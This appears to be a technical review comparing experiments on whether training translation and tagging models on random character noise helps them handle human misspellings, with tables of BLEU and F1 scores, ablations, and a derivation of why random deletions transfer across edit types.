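Karpukhin and colleagues fed the output of the character CNN into a transformer, which had by then replaced LSTMs in most translation systems. Their training noise was lighter and more varied. It left 60% of words clean and divided the rest evenly among deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps. According to the first version of their paper, they left one-letter words unchanged and never swapped the first or last letter of a word.

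The training data contained no human misspellings, and the validation set, used to monitor training, had no noise of any kind. For the test, the program selected either a quarter of the words or all of them, and replaced each selected word with a misspelling if the list had one.

| Source language | Words misspelled | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noise training | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
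| German | none | 34.20 | 33.53 | – |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 54.1% |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50.0% |
| French | none | 39.61 | 39.94 | – |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | 39.3% |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28.3% |
| Czech | none | 27.48 | 27.09 | – |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | 18.9% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | 20.9% |

Noise training helped in every language at both settings, and it changed the score on clean text by less than one point. The most striking gain was in German at the maximum rate, where the score rose from 12.49 to 23.34. That is still about 11 points below the clean-trained model's score on clean text, so noise training recovered only part of the loss.

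The recovery share depends more on the language than on the rate of misspelling. At the higher setting, it drops much only in French. More than half the words are misspelled in that case, which probably leaves the model too few intact words to work from.

Most users misspell far fewer than one word in ten, and at low rates the benefit is small. The first version of the paper includes a third setting, in which the program was set to misspell one word in sixteen. In German this altered 2.4% of words, and noise training raised the score only from 32.73 to 32.95. In Czech it altered 1.6% of words, and noise training lowered the score by 0.12. In French it altered 3.3% of words, and noise training raised the score by 1.15. If the small loss on clean text is real, noise training improves scores in German and Czech only when roughly one word in fifty is misspelled. However, these differences are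 small enough to be due to chance, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

Of the four edits, random deletions helped most with German misspellings. The training made little difference on posts from Reddit.

### Both results on one scale

The recovery share makes the two results comparable. For Belinkov and Bisk, the natural choice is the mixture of full scrambles and keyboard typos, which was their best training without human misspellings in German and French. In German it regained

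(15.59 − 14.02) ÷ (34.79 − 14.02) = 1.57 ÷ 20.77 = 7.6%

of the loss. For Karpukhin and colleagues at the maximum rate, the sum is

(23.34 − 12.49) ÷ (34.20 − 12.49) = 10.85 ÷ 21.71 = 50.0%.

The table below gives the same calculation for the other languages and shows how each kind of training changed the BLEU score on clean text.

| | German | French | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery share, Belinkov and Bisk | 7.6% | 5.1% | −9.4% |
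| Recovery share, Karpukhin and colleagues | 50.0% | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| Change on clean text, Belinkov and Bisk | −2.76 | −3.31 | −4.53 |
| Change on clean text, Karpukhin and colleagues | −0.67 | +0.33 | −0.39 |

German is the fairest comparison because the two clean-trained models perform similarly, scoring 34.79 and 34.20 on clean text and 14.02 and 12.49 on misspellings. About 40% of the words are misspelled in each test. A large difference in test difficulty therefore can't explain the gap between 7.6% and 50.0%.

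The two studies are harder to compare in French and Czech. In French, Karpukhin and colleagues' program altered 54% of words and Belinkov and Bisk's altered 41%. In Czech, the figures were 25% and 51%. Neither paper explains the differences, although both name the same sources for these two languages. Karpukhin and colleagues' Czech test was therefore much milder. Their French test was harsher, but noise training still recovered more than five times as large a share of the loss as it did in Belinkov and Bisk's.

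The results of the two experiments disagree, but in both, transfer was best in German, weaker in French and worst in Czech.

### What injected misspellings can and cannot show

Injecting misspellings into the text isolates the effect of spelling, and the errors are ones people really made. A model that recovers half of the lost translation quality must have learned something useful about misspellings that its training program did not deliberately produce.

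It is harder to say how much that would help a real user, because the error rate in these tests is artificial. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) added errors from Wikipedia's edit history to requests for flight information. They asked language experts whether the results were realistic, imagining a user who was in a hurry, careless or not a native speaker. The experts saw requests with 5%, 10% or 20% of the words altered, without knowing the rate. They accepted about 95% of the requests as realistic when 10% of the words were altered in French and Spanish, 20% in German and 5% in Hindi.

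By that standard, the maximum setting in both translation experiments is far too noisy, with at least 40% of German and French words misspelled. Karpukhin and colleagues' lower setting, with 10% of words misspelled in German and 13% in French, is close to what the experts accepted. The recovery shares there are slightly higher than at the maximum, so their result doesn't depend on extreme noise. Belinkov and Bisk report their noise-trained models only at the maximum, so their results don't show whether their mixtures would have done better on milder text.

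Some listed errors are not misspellings in the ordinary sense. Belinkov and Bisk note that the French list consists mostly of wrong accents, wrong conjugations and confusion of words that sound the same, while the Czech essays contain errors of inflection and colloquial forms. A reader may not be able to correct such errors, and training on random letter changes is unlikely to teach a model to correct them either. The experts in Cooper Stickland and colleagues' experiment rejected a French request for flights to "Son Diego", in which the program had apparently treated "San" as a misspelled French word. In longer sentences, injecting many errors sometimes changed the correct answer to the task.

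Choosing at random among a word's recorded errors is also unrealistic, because a misspelling that one learner made once is as likely to be picked as one that thousands of people make every day. Cooper Stickland and colleagues make an easy improvement by choosing errors in proportion to how often they occur.

Gaps in the list can also make results misleading. In *Character-based NMT with Transformer*, Gupta, Besacier and colleagues (2019) used Belinkov and Bisk's German list to test models trained on clean text. BLEU fell much more slowly with each step in the nominal noise rate than it did for random edits, which they attribute mainly to most words having no entry in the list. A slow decline in BLEU on misspellings therefore doesn't show that human errors are easier for a model than random ones.

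### Later experiments with injected misspellings

In 2024, Peters and Martins, in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, still called it an open question whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural errors. The results of the later experiments that use misspelling lists are mostly closer to those of Karpukhin and colleagues, though Czech is an exception.

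Wang, Zhang and Xing (2020) ran the closest replication in *Word Shape Matters*. They mainly studied a way of representing letters by their printed shapes, but for comparison they also trained an ordinary character-CNN transformer on the same three language pairs, with the same four edits. The table gives the ordinary model's scores.

| Source language | Clean training, clean text | Clean training, misspellings | Noise training, clean text | Noise training, misspellings | Recovery share |
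|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 57.35 | 28.86 | 57.36 | 48.72 | 70% |
| German | 55.45 | 26.76 | 50.78 | 38.22 | 40% |
| Czech | 46.31 | 30.78 | 36.77 | 28.90 | −12% |

The gains in French and German support the idea that noise training transfers to human misspellings. In Czech, noise training made results worse on misspellings and lowered the score on clean text by nearly 10 points, which suggests that the training itself went poorly. The paper's scores are also oddly high. Its French model scored 57 on a benchmark where two other groups got 40 and 43, probably because the scoring was different, so only comparisons within the paper are reliable.

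Wang, Zhang and Xing found that training a French model on swaps alone raised its score on misspellings from 28.86 to 50.15, a recovery share of 75%. But Belinkov and Bisk's swap-trained French model did slightly worse on misspellings than their clean-trained one. Both models were trained on swaps, so the kind of edit can't fully explain the different results.

In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) studied the same question in a different task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in English and German text. They trained on a mixture of clean sentences and copies with random character insertions, deletions and substitutions, and tested on Belinkov and Bisk's misspellings. Their taggers used several kinds of pretrained word representation, including BERT and FLAIR, a character-level language model. They kept the pretrained parts fixed, so only the layers on top could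 adapt to the noise.

Noise training helped in all eight combinations of model and data set. With BERT in English, it raised the F1 score on misspelled text from 65.65 to 75.44, recovering 39% of the gap to the clean-text score of 90.91. With FLAIR, it recovered 50% of the gap in English and 62% and 64% on two German data sets. Scores on clean text changed by about half a point at most. This is good evidence that transfer to listed misspellings is not limited to translation or to one character CNN.

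Namysl and colleagues also used a second collection of misspellings, from a different research group. The recovery shares on it range from 20% to 82%, and BERT again had the lowest. The English models' shares are unreliable because those models lost only 3 to 6 points, but some of the German losses were large. The German model with the greatest loss, which combined ordinary word vectors with letter vectors, rose from 54.86 to 75.66, close to its clean score of 80.32.

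Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested whether noise in English training data protects a multilingual model against noise in other languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a pretrained model that covers about a hundred languages, on English requests for travel information. The training noise combined typos with capital letters, abbreviations and other changes. The F1 score for marking details such as cities and dates rose from 62.30 to 74.62 on requests in several languages with injected errors.

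XLM-R without noise training scored 71.45 on the clean requests, so the rise is larger than the loss caused by the errors. The recovery share is 135%, which makes no sense as a measure of robustness. The extra examples must have made the model better at the task in general. When Cooper Stickland and colleagues added a further round of pretraining on Wikipedia corrections, the score on clean requests rose to 84.07, and they suspect that their method mostly improves the model's overall quality. On a second set of requests, English noise training raised the F1 score from 61.63 to 66.44, compared with 68.01 for ordinary XLM-R on clean text. That would be a recovery share of 75%, but this gain may also reflect general improvement rather than robustness.

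Gupta and colleagues came close to a full replication. They trained German-to-English transformers on random edits to TED talks, but tested them only on other random edits, not on the misspelling list. Their results do show how much the unit of text can matter. With a vocabulary of 5,000 subword tokens, training on any one type of edit (deletions, insertions, substitutions or swaps) improved scores on each of the others by 2.5 to 8.6 BLEU points. With single characters, scores on the other types changed by −2.4 to +2.6 points, and more fell than rose. The character model had less to regain, because random edits lowered its score by 3.5 to 8.7 points without this training, compared with 10 to 12 for the subword model.

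## What explains the disagreement

In German, training on Belinkov and Bisk's best mixture of artificial noise recovered 7.6% of the performance lost to human misspellings, while training on Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture recovered 50.0%. The two teams used different edits, but their training also differed in other ways.

| | Belinkov and Bisk | Karpukhin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Edit types in the mixture | full scrambles, neighbouring keys | deletions, insertions, substitutions, swaps |
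| Words altered in training | nearly all | 40% |
| How edits mix | one type per sentence | types vary from word to word |
| Errors on each pass through the data | the same | newly drawn |
| Translation model | LSTM | transformer |

All of these changed at once, so the two scores alone can't show which change mattered. Other experiments test some of the differences separately.

### Deletions and the other edit types

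Karpukhin and colleagues retrained their German model with one of four edit types at a time, and then with three of the four. They tested every model on text with the maximum number of misspellings. The table also shows recovery shares calculated from their scores.

| Training noise | BLEU on misspellings | Change from clean training | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.49 | – | – |
| Deletions only | 17.39 | +4.90 | 23% |
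| Insertions only | 15.00 | +2.51 | 12% |
| Swaps only | 14.04 | +1.55 | 7% |
| Substitutions only | 11.99 | −0.50 | −2% |
| All four | 23.34 | +10.85 | 50% |
| All except deletions | 14.96 | +2.47 | 11% |
| All except insertions | 18.81 | +6.32 | 29% |
| All except substitutions | 20.23 | +7.74 | 36% |
| All except swaps | 23.07 | +10.58 | 49% |

Training on deletions alone gives a larger gain than training on any other single kind of noise, and removing deletions from the full mixture lowers the score the most, by 8.38 points. Karpukhin and colleagues report the same trend in French and Czech but don't give the scores.

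The single-edit models were trained with errors in only 10% of words, compared with 40% for the model trained on all four edit types. The gap between deletions alone (17.39) and the full mixture (23.34) could therefore come from the greater variety of errors or from the larger number of them. Comparisons between the single-edit models are fairer because all had the same amount of noise, and among these, deletion training beat substitution training by more than five points.

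The model trained without deletions is the most useful for explaining the disagreement. It had the same architecture as the full model and was trained on plenty of clean words, with new errors on every pass, but it recovered only 11% of the loss, close to the 7.6% in Belinkov and Bisk's experiment. So without deletions, the rest of Karpukhin and colleagues' method was not enough to produce the large gain. Adding substitutions and swaps to insertions didn't help at all, since insertions alone scored 15.00.

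Substitutions lowered the score slightly when used alone, but removing them from the full mixture also lowered it, by 3.11 points. They may be useful only in combination with other edits, or the model may have benefited from more noise. Chance could also explain the smaller differences, because the paper gives one score per model and no margin of error.

Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that Belinkov and Bisk's earlier study failed because it trained only on substitutions and swaps. But that study's best mixture included scrambles. None of Karpukhin and colleagues' models was trained on only scrambles and keyboard typos, or on only substitutions and swaps. Their closest models were trained on swaps alone or substitutions alone, and neither recovered more than 7%.

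Two results described earlier suggest that training on deletions isn't always essential. Wang, Zhang and Xing's French model recovered 75% of its loss after training on swaps alone, though their scores were unusually high throughout. In Eger and Benz's experiments, training on keyboard typos prepared RoBERTa for human misspellings better than any other single type of artificial noise, including vowel removal and truncation, which both delete letters. The importance of deletions may therefore depend on the model, the language or the noise rate.

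### What human misspellings consist of

If training on deletions helps because people often leave letters out, omissions should be common in real misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of their German misspellings by hand. They classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% as omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren" or "Babysiter" for "Babysitter". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters ("Eltren" for "Eltern"), insertions and spelling variants. With so few examples, either percentage could be off by 15 points.

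Belinkov and Bisk noted that their artificial noise did not directly reproduce either of the two largest groups of real German errors, phonetic errors and omissions. But these groups mix the cause of an error with its form. "Gekrigt" for "gekriegt" is classed as phonetic because it misrepresents the length of a vowel, yet deleting one letter produces it. "Tud" is one substitution away from "Tut". Random edits can therefore produce both errors, although they will also produce many that no German speaker would make. Karpukhin and colleagues in effect tested half of Belinkov and Bisk's diagnosis, by adding omissions without modelling pronunciation.

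They also calculated the percentage of misspelled words in their tests that were one edit away from the correct word. The table shows these percentages, with the sums and the recovery shares at the maximum noise setting for comparison.

| | German | French | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deletion | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.6 |
| One insertion | 26.5 | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| One substitution | 17.0 | 9.7 | 41.7 |
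| One swap | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Any one of the four | 66.1 | 35.5 | 54.8 |
| One deletion or insertion | 43.1 | 23.2 | 12.7 |
| Recovery share | 50.0 | 28.3 | 20.9 |

German has the highest share of errors that one deletion or insertion can produce, and Czech has the lowest. The recovery share follows the same order across the three languages. This fits the idea that noise training works best when the artificial errors resemble the human ones, but three languages would line up this way by chance one time in six. The languages also differ in where their misspellings came from and in how many words the test altered.

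The match disappears when all four edits are counted. Substitutions make up 41.7% of the Czech errors, which moves Czech ahead of French, but the model recovered little. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that random substitutions may imitate real ones poorly. A real Czech substitution often exchanges particular letters, such as *z* and *s*, while a random one can put any letter in any position.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a random insertion is just as unlikely to match a particular human error, yet insertion training helped. The German figures also don't show a simple link between how common an error is and how much training on it helps. Deletions and substitutions each account for about 17% of the errors, but deletion training gave the largest gain and substitution training gave none. Insertions are more common than deletions, but training on them helped only half as much.

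The German table also fits poorly with Belinkov and Bisk's sample, in which omissions were much more common than insertions. That sample is small and may be unrepresentative. The two counts also measure different things, since the table counts an altered word every time it appears in running text. The table treats adding a wrong ending as an insertion, whereas Belinkov and Bisk classed wrong verb forms separately. The table may also describe the edits that turn a misspelling back into the correct word, which would swap the labels for deletions and insertions but leave their sum unchanged.

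### Larger counts of human errors

Later counts broadly support Damerau's 1964 figure of about 80% single-edit errors. Kukich's survey, *Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, reports a count in which only 6% of 50,000 misspellings in databases contained more than one edit. *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English* (Flor, Futagi and colleagues, 2015) studied 3,000 essays that candidates typed under time pressure, without a spellchecker, for two English-language admissions tests. Among 21,142 misspellings that were not themselves English words, 83% of those by native speakers were one edit away from the intended word and 13% were two edits away. For non-native speakers, the figures were 79% and 14%.

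The difference between native and non-native speakers disappeared when Flor and colleagues compared essays with the same score on the graduate admissions test. Weaker writers made more severe errors, whatever their first language. *Spellcheckers*, an article on correction software, draws a related distinction between typing slips, which mostly involve one letter, and true misspellings, for which correcting a single letter is less useful. Training on noise that makes one random edit per word therefore probably protects a model better against typing slips than against true misspellings.

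The misspellings in the translation tests are unusually severe by this standard, since only 36% to 66% of them, depending on the language, are a single edit away from the correct word. This is partly because the lists include grammatical errors and confused words, which Flor and colleagues' figure leaves out, and because choosing from the lists at random overrepresents rare misspellings. If noise training works best on single edits, the recovery shares in the translation tests may underestimate its benefit for ordinary typing errors.

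The tests also tend to misspell different words than people do. In the essays Flor and colleagues studied, the error rate rose steeply with word length. Non-native speakers with middling scores misspelled 4.3% of six-letter words but 14.4% of ten-letter words. The German list mostly affects short, common words, where one wrong letter leaves much less of the word intact. Karpukhin and colleagues' training noise gives nearly every word the same chance of an error, regardless of length.

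Deletions and insertions are also prominent in a collection of corrections from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and documentation. Hagiwara and Mita (2019), in *GitHub Typo Corpus*, list the ten most common changes in the English corrections, and all ten insert or delete a single letter or space. Seven of them insert something the writer left out. Substitutions could still be common overall, because they are spread across hundreds of possible letter pairs, each counted as a separate change. Some of the listed changes are probably corrections of grammar, such as adding a missing plural *s*.

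### Does the noise have to imitate people?

Belinkov and Bisk call for linguistically informed noise, which suggests that choosing letters at random is a serious weakness. In *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) compared random errors with realistic ones, although the realistic errors came from text-recognition software and not from people. They turned ten million English sentences into images, ran the software on them, and used the results to estimate which letters it confuses. They then trained systems to find names in news text, using either these confusions or uniformly random insertions, deletions and substitutions.

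The test text had human misspellings in about 16% of its words. The system trained on clean text scored an F1 of 88.79 on it, compared with 92.54 on clean text. Training with random noise raised the score on misspellings to 90.77 and training with scanner noise raised it to 90.82, so each recovered slightly more than half the loss. Noise from a neural network that imitated scanner errors in more detail gave a similar score, 90.92. Changing which letters the noise confused therefore had almost no effect on transfer to human misspellings.

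Namysl and colleagues also retrained FLAIR, which supplied their word representations, on the scanned text. This raised the score on misspellings from 88.79 to 89.60, even though the name finder itself was trained only on clean text. They infer that scanner errors and human errors have something in common. Both include insertions, deletions and substitutions of single letters, which may be enough to explain the improvement.

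None of this noise imitated human misspellings, so imitating them could still help. In the chatbot experiment by Sengupta and colleagues, training on artificial misspellings modelled on real data recovered more of the lost performance than training on random edits does in most experiments. But the experiment had no comparable model trained on uniformly random misspellings, so it can't isolate the effect of imitation. Random noise can clearly produce substantial transfer, but it is still unclear how much more a model could gain from imitations of human misspellings.

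### Misspellings shared by training and test

Belinkov and Bisk also concluded that only models trained on human misspellings could translate text containing them reasonably well. This conclusion is doubtful because the training and test misspellings came from the same list. They acknowledge in a footnote that some of the same replacements inevitably occur in both.

The German list has about 3,400 misspellings, and 37% of the roughly 4 million words in the training text have an entry in it. The program therefore made roughly 1.5 million replacements, an average of more than 400 for each misspelling. A model could learn "Trozdem" as it would any other German word, without learning anything about spelling errors in general.

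In the same footnote, Belinkov and Bisk report checking what share of the words in the test text were absent from the training text. This share was about the same when both texts contained human misspellings as when both were clean, but it was higher with each kind of artificial noise. The human misspellings were thus about as familiar to the model trained on them as correct words are to a model trained on clean text.

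The German model trained on misspellings recovered 99% of the loss. The French and Czech models recovered 74% and 72%, and the average number of repetitions in those languages was much lower, at about 12 and 60. This is consistent with memorization, but the languages differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

Karpukhin and colleagues tested the idea more directly by splitting the misspellings into two parts, training a model on one and testing it on the other. The model performed very similarly to one trained without any noise. Training on some human misspellings therefore gave almost no protection against others, even though training on random edits had recovered up to half the lost performance.

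Using the same list of misspellings for training and testing removes most of the support for the claim that only human noise prepares a model for human noise. It also helps explain why Belinkov and Bisk's misspelling-trained models did so badly on keyboard typos and swaps. But it doesn't explain why their models trained on artificial noise did badly on misspellings. Those models weren't trained on the list, so sharing it made them look worse by comparison but didn't affect their scores.

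Karpukhin and colleagues describe the result of the split-list test in one sentence and print no scores. They also don't state whether they kept all the misspellings of a word in the same part of the list, which would make the test harder. They suggest that the misspellings were too uniform to teach the model a general tolerance. Half the German list contains only about 1,700 misspellings, while a program that generates random errors can make many thousands of different ones. A much larger collection of human misspellings might work better, and this could be tested at least in English, where Hagiwara and Mita's corpus contains more than 350,000 corrections.

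### Noise rate and clean text

Karpukhin and colleagues credit their result to "the right kind and the right amount" of noise in the first version of their paper, but refer to the right blend in the published version. Neither version includes an experiment that varies the amount of noise while keeping the edit types the same.

Namysl and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the training noise rate in their earlier name-finding experiment, where they varied the rate and tested the English models on scanner errors. Every rate above zero worked better than clean training, and rates from 10% to 30% worked best. Heigold and colleagues likewise found that the rate made little difference in German tagging. Both results suggest that the rate is not critical within a moderate range, but neither experiment tested it on human misspellings or altered nearly every word, as Belinkov and Bisk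 did.

Namysl and colleagues' training also controlled how much the model learned from clean text. The model saw each sentence in a clean and a noisy version, and training minimized

loss = loss on the clean version + α × loss on the noisy version

where α sets the weight of the noise. Values of α from 0.5 to 2 worked best, and a value of 5 lowered the score on clean text. In another method, the model learned the labels only from the clean version, while training encouraged it to give the same output for the noisy one. With FLAIR in English, this recovered 43% of the loss on Belinkov and Bisk's misspellings, compared with 50% for the ordinary method. Both methods kept the clean version, so they don't show what happens without it.

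Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of full scrambles and keyboard typos left very few long words intact, but the German model trained on it lost only 2.76 points on clean text. The model could evidently handle correctly spelled words, which made up about 60% of the misspelled test. A lack of clean training text can therefore directly explain only a small part of the loss on that test. It could still have an indirect effect if a model learns to tolerate errors better when it sees both the correct and incorrect forms of the same word.

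### Fresh or fixed errors

Drawing new errors on every pass through the training text, as Karpukhin and colleagues did, should matter most for rare words. In a fixed copy, a word that occurs a thousand times can still receive many different errors, but a word that occurs once has the same misspelling on every pass. If the program alters every word, the rare word's correct form never appears in training. With Karpukhin and colleagues' method, the rare word would appear correctly on most passes and with various errors on the others.

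None of the experiments described here compares fresh and fixed noise with everything else equal. The split-list test suggests that variety matters, but it also changed the source of the errors. Namysl and colleagues also drew new errors on every pass, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from fresh noise and how much from the edit types. In Karpukhin and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without deletions still recovered little despite fresh noise, so fresh noise was not enough by itself there.

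### Architecture

The details of the character CNN may matter more than the choice between an LSTM and a transformer. Belinkov and Bisk's filters were all six characters wide, while Karpukhin and colleagues followed Kim and colleagues in combining several widths, starting from a single character. The shorter filters can still match intact runs of letters in a misspelled word. Karpukhin and colleagues also represented each letter with 256 numbers, while Belinkov and Bisk used 25.

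Architecture affects how much misspellings reduce a model's performance. *CharacterBERT* (2020) compares BERT with a version that builds its word representations from characters, on a task that requires inferences from medical text. The two models were less than one F1 point apart on clean text. When 40% of the test words had a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, the character-based model was about five points ahead. Both improved when the training data had the same kinds of noise, and the character-based model kept its advantage. Because the training and test noise matched, the experiment doesn't measure transfer to other kinds of noise.

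The name-finding experiments are more useful here because Namysl and colleagues applied the same noise training to four kinds of word representation and tested them on Belinkov and Bisk's misspellings. In English, the recovery share was 39% with BERT, 44% with ordinary word vectors combined with letter vectors, 50% with FLAIR and 54% with ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. An LSTM also assigned the labels in every system, so substantial transfer doesn't require a transformer.

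Like Karpukhin and colleagues' model, these systems were trained on clean text and fresh errors that included deletions and insertions. Their training noise had no swaps, which is consistent with the finding that removing swaps from the German mixture barely hurt performance. The choice between an LSTM and a transformer therefore probably does not explain the disagreement, although the effect of CNN filter width remains untested.

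### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The simplest test would keep Karpukhin and colleagues' model and training method but use Belinkov and Bisk's edits. The program would leave 60% of words clean, scramble 20% and put a neighbouring-key typo in the other 20%, drawing new errors on every pass. If the German recovery share stayed near 8%, the edit types would explain most of the disagreement. If it rose towards 50%, the noise rate, the fresh errors or the architecture would have to explain the disagreement.

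The reverse test would put random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps into Belinkov and Bisk's setup, with an error in nearly every word and one fixed noisy copy. A large gain would show that the right edits work even with heavy, repeated noise. If both tests gave intermediate results, the factors would probably depend on one another. Researchers would then need to train a model for every combination of edit types, noise rate, fresh or fixed errors, and architecture. Two options for each would require 16 models, or 48 if each combination were trained from three random starting points to measure chance variation.

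Training two more models would help explain the ablation results. One would train on text with deletions in 40% of words and no other noise, to show whether the full mixture does better because its noise is more varied or because there is more of it. The other would train on text with only substitutions and swaps, at the same total rate. All the models should be tested on the same misspellings, and any model trained on human errors should be tested on words that were not in the part of the list used to train it.

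The training sets have only about 200,000 sentence pairs, so these experiments would cost little to run by current standards. But Sperduti and Moreo find that the number of papers on misspellings has fallen since large language models arrived, and that few new methods for handling misspellings have appeared. They attribute this to the cost of experimenting with such models.

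## Why training on one edit can protect against another, in theory

Training on one kind of noise might protect against another for two reasons. One kind can include the other as a special case, as scrambles include swaps. The two kinds can also lead to the same damaged string. For example, removing the last letter of either "whale" or the typo "whalz" leaves "whal". The experiments can test predictions based on each explanation.

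### Swaps as a special case of scrambles

Swaps and scrambles keep a word's letters but change their order, as in Belinkov and Bisk's "nosie" and "iones" for "noise". A keyboard typo, such as "noide", replaces a letter.

The letters of "noise" have 120 possible orders, and "nosie" is one of them, so a model that can translate the word in any order can translate it after a swap. The reverse doesn't hold, because swapping two adjacent inner letters produces only "niose" and "nosie". A model can cope with both by relying on the first and last letters, which a full scramble can move. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's experiment, where training on full scrambles helped with swaps but training on swaps didn't help with full scrambles.

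A random scramble of "noise" produces the swap "nosie" only once in 120 tries on average, and a nine-letter word with no repeated letters has 362,880 orders. Training can't include most of them, so the model has to learn a general rule that letter order doesn't matter. Swaps are then harmless, even ones that never occurred in training.

Belinkov and Bisk's letter-averaging model ignores letter order by design. Trained on clean French text, it scored 34.26 BLEU on both clean and scrambled text, but 4.27 on keyboard typos. The character CNN scored 8.26 on the same typos, so ignoring letter order gave no protection against wrong letters.

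Ignoring letter order also has a drawback, because the model can't distinguish "form" and "from". On clean text, the letter-averaging model scored about 8 points lower than the character CNN in French and 7 points lower in German.

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) uses a less drastic version of this idea. Its recogniser reads a word's first and last letters separately and treats the inner letters as an unordered collection. It then passes the corrected text to a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one version, which replaces unrecognised words with "a", accuracy was 88.3% both on clean text and after one or two inner swaps chosen to cause errors. One wrong key, chosen the same way, lowered accuracy to 78.8%.

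The fact that some reorderings are special cases of others doesn't explain all the transfer between them. Belinkov and Bisk's models trained on swaps also did well on inner scrambles, although most inner scrambles of a long word are not single swaps.

### Filters that ignore position

A character CNN can become insensitive to order if its filters give every position the same weights. Let C[j, d] be the *d*-th number in the vector of the letter at position *j*, and H[j, d] the filter's weight for that number. The filter computes

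Σⱼ Σ_d C[j, d] × H[j, d]

If the weights are the same at every position, H[j, d] can be written as h[d], and the sum becomes

Σ_d h[d] × (Σⱼ C[j, d])

The part in brackets adds up the letter vectors, and a sum doesn't depend on order, so rearranging the letters under the filter doesn't change its output.

Belinkov and Bisk looked for such filters in their trained models. They calculated how much each filter's weights varied across its six positions, then averaged over all 1,000 filters. In all three languages, the average variance was much smaller in models trained on full scrambles than in those trained on keyboard typos or human misspellings. Models trained on a mixture of the three fell in between.

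The translation scores support the same explanation. The French model trained on full scrambles scored almost the same on clean text and on all three kinds of reordering. On clean text it scored 5 points higher than the letter-averaging model, so its filters must have done more than average the letters.

The evidence from the weights is weaker than the evidence from the scores. Belinkov and Bisk did not include a model trained on clean text in this comparison, so it can't show whether training on scrambles evened out the weights or training on the other kinds of noise made them more uneven. Variance also falls if all of a filter's weights shrink, even if their relative sizes stay the same.

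They also speculate that different filters in the mixed model handle different kinds of noise. An average over 1,000 filters can't test this, because the same intermediate value could come from a mix of very even and very uneven filters or from filters that are all moderately uneven.

### Deletion as common ground

Suppose a program deletes each letter of a word with probability *p*, independently of the others. If it makes the same random choices for "whale" and "whalz", it deletes the *e* exactly when it deletes the *z*. With probability *p*, it deletes both, and the results are identical.

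The overlap between the two sets of possible results is the sum, over every string *z*, of the smaller of its two probabilities:

overlap = Σ_z min(P(z | whale), P(z | whalz)) ≥ p

The same reasoning works for the other edits.

| Misspelling of "whale" | Edit | The results match if the program deletes | Overlap is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| whalz | substitution | *e* from one word and *z* from the other | p |
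| wxhale | insertion | the extra *x* | p |
| whle | deletion | the *a* of "whale" | p |
| wahle | swap | *h* from both words, or *a* from both | 2p − p² |

A swap gives a larger overlap because deleting either of the swapped letters removes the difference between the two strings. The results can differ only if the program keeps both letters, which happens with probability (1 − p)².

For *k* separate edits, deleting all the affected letters makes the results match, so the overlap is at least pᵏ. With *p* at 0.9, this minimum is 90% for one edit and 73% for three. With *p* at 0.1, it is 10% for one edit and 0.1% for three. A scramble can lower the guaranteed overlap as much as several edits do. For example, "whale" and "hlewa" both become "hle" if the program deletes the *w* and the *a* from each, which guarantees an overlap of only p².

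Other kinds of noise are less likely to make a word and its misspelling match. Substitutions never change a word's length, so they can't make "whale" and "whle" match. A random insertion has a one in 130 chance of turning "whle" into "whale", because it has to put the right letter in the right place. A random deletion turns "whale" into "whle" one time in five. This fits the German ablation by Karpukhin and colleagues, in which deletions helped most with human misspellings and insertions came next.

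The match could be a coincidence, because the noise in that experiment was very light. The deletion-only model trained on text with one letter missing from one word in ten. Under that noise, the overlap between "whale" and "whalz" is only 0.1 × 1/5, or 2%.

The derivation also assumes that the program deletes letters from both the correct and the misspelled word, whereas ordinary noise training changes only the training text. A model trained on deletions may have learned to read "whal", but a user who types "whalz" also adds a z, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it. This might explain why deletion training made MUDE, the word recogniser that Wang and colleagues tested, worse at handling insertions.

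Deletion can also turn words with different meanings into the same string. "Whale" and "while" are one substitution apart, so their overlap is at least *p*, as it is for "whale" and "whalz". Deleting one letter can turn "whale" into another English word, "wale" or "hale". If the training translation is still "baleine", the model can learn the right answer only from the rest of the sentence.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, reject any edit that produces a word in the vocabulary, because such an edit can change the meaning of the text. In their example, an edit turns the German "nacht" (night) into "nackt", and "naked" is then the correct translation.

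### A guarantee from random deletions

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) used this overlap in *RS-Del* to prove a guarantee for classifiers. Their method makes many copies of an input, deletes randomly chosen elements from each, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. They train the classifier on inputs with the same kind of deletions, because a classifier trained on intact inputs usually does badly on such copies.

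Suppose a share *μ* of the copies vote for the winning label. If somebody then inserts, deletes or substitutes up to *r* elements in the input, the label's share is still at least

μ − 1 + pʳ

This follows from the overlap. The edited input produces the same copies as the original with probability at least pʳ, so the label can lose at most 1 − pʳ of the votes. It keeps a majority as long as

r ≤ log(3/2 − μ) ÷ log p

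The guarantee covers insertions and substitutions even though the method only uses deletions, so it is a proven case of transfer between edit types. Similar inputs only need to produce similar distributions of damaged copies, and deletions alone achieve this. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the noise has to match the errors exactly.

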